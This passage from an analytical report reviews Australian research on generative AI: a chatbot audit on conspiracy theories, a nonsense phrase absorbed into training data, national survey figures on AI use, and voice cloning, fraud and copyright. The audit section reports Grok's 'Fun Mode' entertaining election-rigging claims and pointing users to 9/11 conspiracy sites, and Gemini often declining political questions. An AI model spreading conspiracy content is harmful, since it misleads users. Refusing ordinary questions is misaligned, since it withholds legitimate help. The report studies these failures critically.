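Between 30 October and 16 December 2024, the researchers tested ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini Flash 1.5, Perplexity and Grok-2 Mini. The article counts seven chatbots because they tested Grok in both its normal mode and its jokey "Fun Mode".

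Five of the conspiracy theories were old: chemtrails, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the 9/11 attacks, Barack Obama's birthplace, and the "Great Replacement" of white populations. Four were new: the claims that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that Donald Trump had staged an attempt on his own life, and that he had rigged the 2024 election.

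The researchers asked 5 to 15 questions about each theory. Some were neutral ("Who killed JFK?") and some leading ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). They coded each answer for ten features, such as whether it countered the theory with facts, pointed to reliable sources, showed empathy or disapproval, or engaged in "bothsidesing" by presenting the theory and the evidence as equally credible.

All the chatbots tended to describe the theories as conspiracy theories and counter them with facts. Perplexity did so most consistently and also pointed to reliable sources. Gemini often declined to answer, especially on politics, and gave stock replies to 36 questions. Grok's Fun Mode performed worst. It joked about whether Trump had rigged the election, left the answer open, and directed people asking about 9/11 to websites that promote the conspiracy theory. Leading questions made little difference. Chatbots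 countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones. The researchers did not ask follow-up questions, as a determined believer would.

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that companies designed their guardrails selectively, focusing mostly on racism, national trauma and well-known political disputes. Their best evidence is that Fun Mode readily entertained other claims about 9/11 but not the false claim that Israel was involved, which suggests that something specific blocked that answer.

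The rest of the case is weaker. Chatbots were much more open to theories about Kennedy's death, which the researchers attribute partly to real unanswered questions and partly to lax guardrails. A third possibility is that the models reflected their training data, which contained decades of speculation about Kennedy's death and many published rebuttals of the claim about Obama's birthplace. Disapproval was most common for the racist theories, but it was also the code on which the researchers agreed least.

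The researchers recommend teaching chatbots to recognise conspiratorial ways of asking questions, instead of blocking one topic at a time. This makes sense for new conspiracy theories, which no list of topics can anticipate, but it could annoy people with innocent questions. The researchers also acknowledge that a blunt refusal might send a curious user to a worse source.

Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the results describe chatbots in late 2024 and are of little use for judging those in late 2026. Bruns, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025) offered the method as a blueprint for regular repeats in *'Just Asking Questions'*, a conference version of the study, but there is no sign of a repeat so far. Later audits cover other questions. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025), for example, compares the news outlets that GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and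 Gemini 2.0 Flash draw on with those in Google News, and those models are now out of date too.

### A nonsense term in papers and models

An audit can find only the errors that someone thinks to ask about. For example, the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" got into scientific papers and then into AI models before anyone thought to look for it. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) calls the term a "digital fossil".

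They trace the term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated accidents. When someone digitised two papers from the 1950s, the software read straight across the columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". The term later appeared in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

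A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Springer Nature retracted that paper. Elsevier at first defended another, about cellulose made by bacteria, saying its editor accepted the term as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". It later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

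Snoswell and colleagues tested whether AI models had learned the phrase by giving them fragments of the original papers to continue. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They identified Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, as the most likely source, based on what is known about each model's training data.

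This is good evidence that the models had learned the phrase, but it doesn't show that scientists got it from a chatbot. Retraction Watch describes signs of paper mills, which sell fake research, and their writers may have copied the phrase from one another. The fragments also strongly hinted at the phrase, so a model might complete an old sentence with the nonsense term and still never produce it when a student asks about microscopes.

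Removing the error is difficult because Common Crawl runs to millions of gigabytes, which few researchers outside large companies can search. Developers also keep the details of their training data secret, and copyright complaints have hampered attempts to reconstruct some of the datasets. A company could filter out every page that contains the phrase, but that would also remove the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense.

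Those articles also give reason to doubt Snoswell and colleagues' suggestion that the fossil may be permanent. Newer models can learn from them that the term is a mistake, and the tests included no model later than Claude 3.5. Errors that nobody has written about are a bigger problem. A chemist noticed this one because it sounded absurd, but a slightly wrong date or dosage would not stand out.

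## Surveys and case studies of everyday use and creative work

The harm from a wrong answer depends partly on how many people use the tools and who they are. Audits can't measure usage, so the centre's researchers added questions about generative AI to a large national survey.

### Who uses generative AI

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index measures whether people can get online, afford it and use digital technology well. ADM+S, RMIT and Swinburne University of Technology produce it with Telstra, a telecommunications company that also supports the research. The researchers first asked about generative AI in 2024, and the results appear in the index's *Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* (2025).

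Researchers for the Australian Digital Inclusion Index post survey invitations to a sample of addresses and accept answers online or on paper, according to the Index's *How we collect the data*. This lets them include people who are offline, whom many surveys of AI use miss because they question people online. In 2024, 3,065 people responded. Two related surveys reached 2,805 First Nations people (Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians), including 807 in remote and very remote communities. Some of this work is done face to face, according to an information sheet for participants from ADM+S (2026).

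The survey found that 45.6% of adults had recently used a generative AI tool. *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows* (Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues, 2025) reports that another Australian study from 2024 found only 39%. The gap is unexpected, because a survey that includes people who are offline should produce a lower figure than an online one, but differences in timing or question wording could easily account for it.

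| Characteristic | Higher recent use | Lower recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34: 69.1% | 75 and over: 10.6% |
| Education | Bachelor's degree: 62% | Completed high school: 37.2% |
| Occupation | Professionals: 67.9% | Machinery operators: 26.7% |
| Home language | Other than English: 58.8% | English only: 41.4% |
| Disability | All adults: 45.6% | People with disability: 33.9% |
| First Nations status | All adults: 45.6% | First Nations people: 36.6% |

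Students had the highest rate of generative AI use, at 78.9%. At the low end, the report gives 4.2% for people who left school in year 10. That figure looks wrong because it is lower than the one for people over 75, and Hegarty and colleagues give 20.6% for everyone who did not complete high school. If year 10 leavers make up half of that group, the other half would have to use AI about as much as people who finished school for both figures to be right. The 20.6% figure is safer to quote.

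Among recent users, 60.2% had sought information or advice for work or study, and only 8.6%, or about 4% of all adults, had used a chatbot for social connection or conversation. This social use was more common among users in remote areas (19%) than in metropolitan areas (7.7%).

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's media release *Digital divide narrows but gaps remain for Australians as GenAI use surges* leaves out the words "of users" and describes people in remote areas as twice as likely to use chatbots this way. This is true only if they are nearly as likely as city residents to use generative AI at all. The 19% may also be based on a small number of people, since only about 2% of Australians live in remote areas.

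The category mixes loneliness with ordinary chat, so it is a poor measure of emotional reliance on AI. *Understanding Australians' reactions to artificial intelligence*, a study by the research agency Verian, addresses that reliance more directly. It found that people with disability were significantly more likely to confide in chatbots about personal struggles, and that over a quarter of people who had used companion apps felt the app encouraged emotional dependence.

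About 14% of generative AI users pay for it, or 6% of adults. The sources also disagree on this figure's base. The Index's report says that 13.7% "of Australians" pay, while Hegarty and colleagues say 13.6% of users. The age figures show that Hegarty and colleagues have the right base. The age groups most likely to pay were 18–34 (18.1%) and 45–54 (13.1%). Given the ages of Australian adults, 13.7% of the whole population could pay only if about 9% of people aged 65 and over subscribed. That is roughly two-thirds of the generative AI users that age, which is hard to believe when only about a quarter of young users would be paying.

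### Whether AI deepens inequality

Hegarty and colleagues warn that an "AI divide" could deepen existing social and economic inequalities. The gaps by education and occupation fit this warning, because the people who use AI most tend to have better-paid work already. But the questions were new in 2024, so the survey can't yet show whether any gap is growing.

The higher use among people who speak another language at home is the clearest exception to the pattern. The researchers plausibly suggest that AI translation may be opening up opportunities for them. But many are students or skilled migrants, so youth and education could explain much of the difference, and the published figures don't adjust for age or education. Age probably also explains part of the gap for people with disability, who are older on average, but it can't explain the gap for First Nations adults, who are younger on average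 than other Australians, so that gap is more worrying than it looks.

General digital skills improved between the 2023 and 2025 editions of the Index, with the average score rising from 64.9 to 73.6 out of 100. The score for people aged 75 and over rose from 23.3 to 41.5, and the score for people who did not complete secondary school rose from 38.5 to 54.4. Both groups remain far behind the average, but the gaps have narrowed. The score covers some abilities relevant to AI, such as judging whether information is trustworthy, but it doesn't measure skill with AI specifically.

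Low use is also a weak sign of disadvantage by itself, since a retired person who never opens ChatGPT may be missing very little. A stronger reason for concern is that AI can harm people who don't use it, for example when a scammer phones with a cloned voice or an agency replaces its phone line with a chatbot. The Index's researchers want agencies to keep some phone and face-to-face services, and governments to set targets for the skills people need to use generative AI safely. Keeping phone services would help people who are offline more than skills targets would.

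The 45.6% figure is now well out of date. *Four in five AI users now engage monthly* (2026), by the commercial analyst Telsyte, puts the number of Australian AI users at 17.4 million, or 77% of people aged 16 and over, up more than 6 million in a year. EY's *From adoption to autonomy* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Australians had used or interacted with AI in the previous six months. Both count AI in general, so neither is directly comparable with the Index, but given growth on this scale, many people must have started using AI since 2024. The Social Research Centre (2026), which runs the Index's fieldwork, has produced a brochure for participants in a 2026 survey. If that survey repeats the AI questions, it will give a first indication of whether the gaps are widening.

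### How voice cloning works

*Voice AI and authenticity* (Burgess, Carlon and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Generative Authenticity project, examines cloned voices by reviewing research, news reports, company policies and law, without collecting new data.

They explain voice cloning through a system called Tortoise. The user supplies recordings of a person speaking, and the software converts them into lists of numbers that represent the person's voice. A language model then uses these numbers to turn typed text into a sequence of audio codes. A second model expands the codes into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's frequencies over time, and a third turns the spectrogram into speech. Tortoise produces several versions, and another model picks the best.

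The result is new speech in the person's style rather than old recordings spliced together. Quality depends on the designers' priorities. Tortoise is slow but captures fine detail, while the faster systems in voice assistants often sound generic. Burgess and colleagues note that commercial systems were not designed to reproduce finer variations in speech, such as a North Queensland way of speaking or a Vietnamese-Australian accent.

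### Scams, identity checks and accessibility

Some institutions treat a voice as proof of identity. In 2023 The Guardian reported that a cloned voice could pass the check used by the welfare agency Centrelink and the Australian Taxation Office. In May 2025, the bank ANZ still had some customers say "My voice confirms my identity" in its app before they could transfer large sums. Voice checks are generally less accurate than fingerprint or iris scans, but they are popular because they need only a microphone.

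If these checks are lax, they let in thieves using cloned voices, but strict checks could lock out people whose natural speech sounds "mechanical". Burgess and colleagues say others often perceive autistic speakers this way. Software that detects fake voices may not solve the problem, because developers trained the leading open models mainly on European and American speakers, and nobody knows how well they work on Australian accents.

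Burgess and colleagues expect synthetic voices to remain detectable in longer conversations, because even a model that imitates human slips will make them too consistently. This prediction is speculative, and a bank would be unwise to rely on it.

The paper describes several frauds, including one in which the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after a worker in Hong Kong believed he was on a call with the chief financial officer. But the paper acknowledges that most evidence on malicious voice cloning consists of anecdotes and patchy incident records, so nobody knows how common it is. When the American organisation Consumer Reports tested six cloning products in late 2024 and early 2025, four let testers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio.

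Doubt about recordings can also help the guilty. When two damaging audio clips of a politician in Tamil Nadu, India, appeared online, he said AI had made both. Forensic analysts rated one as 87% likely to be real and found the other too poor in quality to judge. Cheap voice cloning makes such denials more believable, whether or not they are true.

Voice AI clearly helps people who can't speak, find keyboards difficult or struggle with a language. But Burgess and colleagues object to the assumption that people with hearing or speech disabilities need a standard synthetic voice in place of their existing ways of communicating. They want disabled people to take part in designing the technology.

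The paper mainly recommends teaching the public when to ask for consent to use a voice, how to handle suspicious calls and where to complain. Libraries and community houses would help to teach this, and the centre has already produced materials with Tactical Tech, a non-profit organisation. The most useful advice is to practise getting out of urgent, emotional calls, since this works however realistic the voice is. Education can't fix a bank's identity check, though. The paper also calls for strong rules and accountability for voice AI companies, but in much less detail than its education proposals.

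### What listeners said about synthetic voices

After the paper, the project invited Australians to share their views in a small survey in March 2026, and 61 people took part (ADM+S, *Voice AI, authenticity and media*, 2026). The reactions were largely negative, according to ADM+S's *New research reveals Australians' concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (2026). Many participants felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised a voice they had heard was artificial. They worried less about fiction and lifestyle programmes than about factual content, much as the news audiences in Thomson's interviews preferred illustrations to photorealistic images.

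Matich, the lead author, describes the survey as a small pilot that does not represent the population. An open invitation also tends to attract people with strong opinions. The answers are more useful for showing why people object than how many do. One participant wrote that "if something is worth expressing, a human should express it", but made an exception for people who need a device to speak. A label or a more realistic voice would not satisfy someone with that view.

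### Creative work and copyright

Participants in the pilot also worried about creative workers, as the photo editors had about photographers. Burgess and colleagues report an estimate by the Australian Association of Voice Actors that AI clones could eliminate or otherwise harm more than 5,000 jobs. The association represents the people at risk, and "otherwise harm" is broad. Simon Kennedy of the association makes a more concrete complaint about consent, saying it is not uncommon for actors to find that someone has cloned their voice without permission, or to lose work to the clone.

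Some performers have welcomed the technology on their own terms. James Earl Jones signed over the right to recreate his voice as Darth Vader, and Paul McCartney used AI to recover John Lennon's voice from an old demo tape. Audiences can accept artificial voices too. Cher's 1998 hit "Believe" helped turn Auto-Tune, a tool for discreetly correcting pitch, into a popular effect, and fans of the Japanese virtual singer Hatsune Miku write songs for her synthetic voice. Burgess and colleagues conclude that a voice can be culturally authentic without sounding human, if it fits listeners' values. This usefully corrects the idea that authentic simply means "not AI", but it doesn't help actors who lose work to clones of their own voices.

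Australian copyright law gives that actor little protection. It covers recordings but not the voice itself, so it may not cover a clone that doesn't directly use a recording. Making the clone may still have involved copying recordings, but the actor would have to prove it. Consumer law can help when a clone appears in a misleading advertisement, and defamation law can help when it damages someone's reputation, but neither covers the ordinary case where a clone replaces an actor at work.

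European Union law lets developers mine online material for data unless the rights holder has opted out, though some lawyers question whether this exception covers voice cloning. Denmark proposed in 2025 to require consent for realistic digital imitations of a person's characteristics, including the voice. Burgess and colleagues are wary of such rights because they treat a voice as something to buy and sell, and because only some people may be able to enforce them. Their concern is fair, since a little-known narrator may have to sign the right away to get work, while a film star can afford to sue.

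Neither the working paper nor the pilot measured how much income creative workers have lost, but APRA AMCOS's *AI and Music* forecasts losses for music. APRA AMCOS, which represents songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, commissioned the research firm Goldmedia to survey its members in May and June 2024. Of the 4,274 who responded, 82% were concerned that AI could stop them making a living from music, and 97% wanted policymakers to give more attention to AI and copyright. Yet 54% agreed that AI could assist the creative process. Among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander respondents, 89% thought AI could lead to cultural appropriation, a harm that estimates of lost revenue don't measure.

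Goldmedia also forecast that 23% of music creators' revenue would be at risk in 2028, or about A$227 million out of A$986 million. The cumulative revenue at risk by then would be A$519 million. To get these figures, it estimated how much income AI-generated music could replace from each source, such as streaming, radio or background music in shops, if governments took no action.

The total that APRA AMCOS calls "damage" is a projection made in 2024, not a record of losses. It leaves out any money AI companies might pay musicians under new licensing schemes, which APRA AMCOS is campaigning for. As a rights organisation, APRA AMCOS has an obvious interest in a large number, and its members had reason to answer a survey about a threat to their income. The responses are good evidence that many musicians are worried and want to be asked and paid, but the forecast depends on guesses about how readily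 broadcasters, shops and listeners will switch to generated music.
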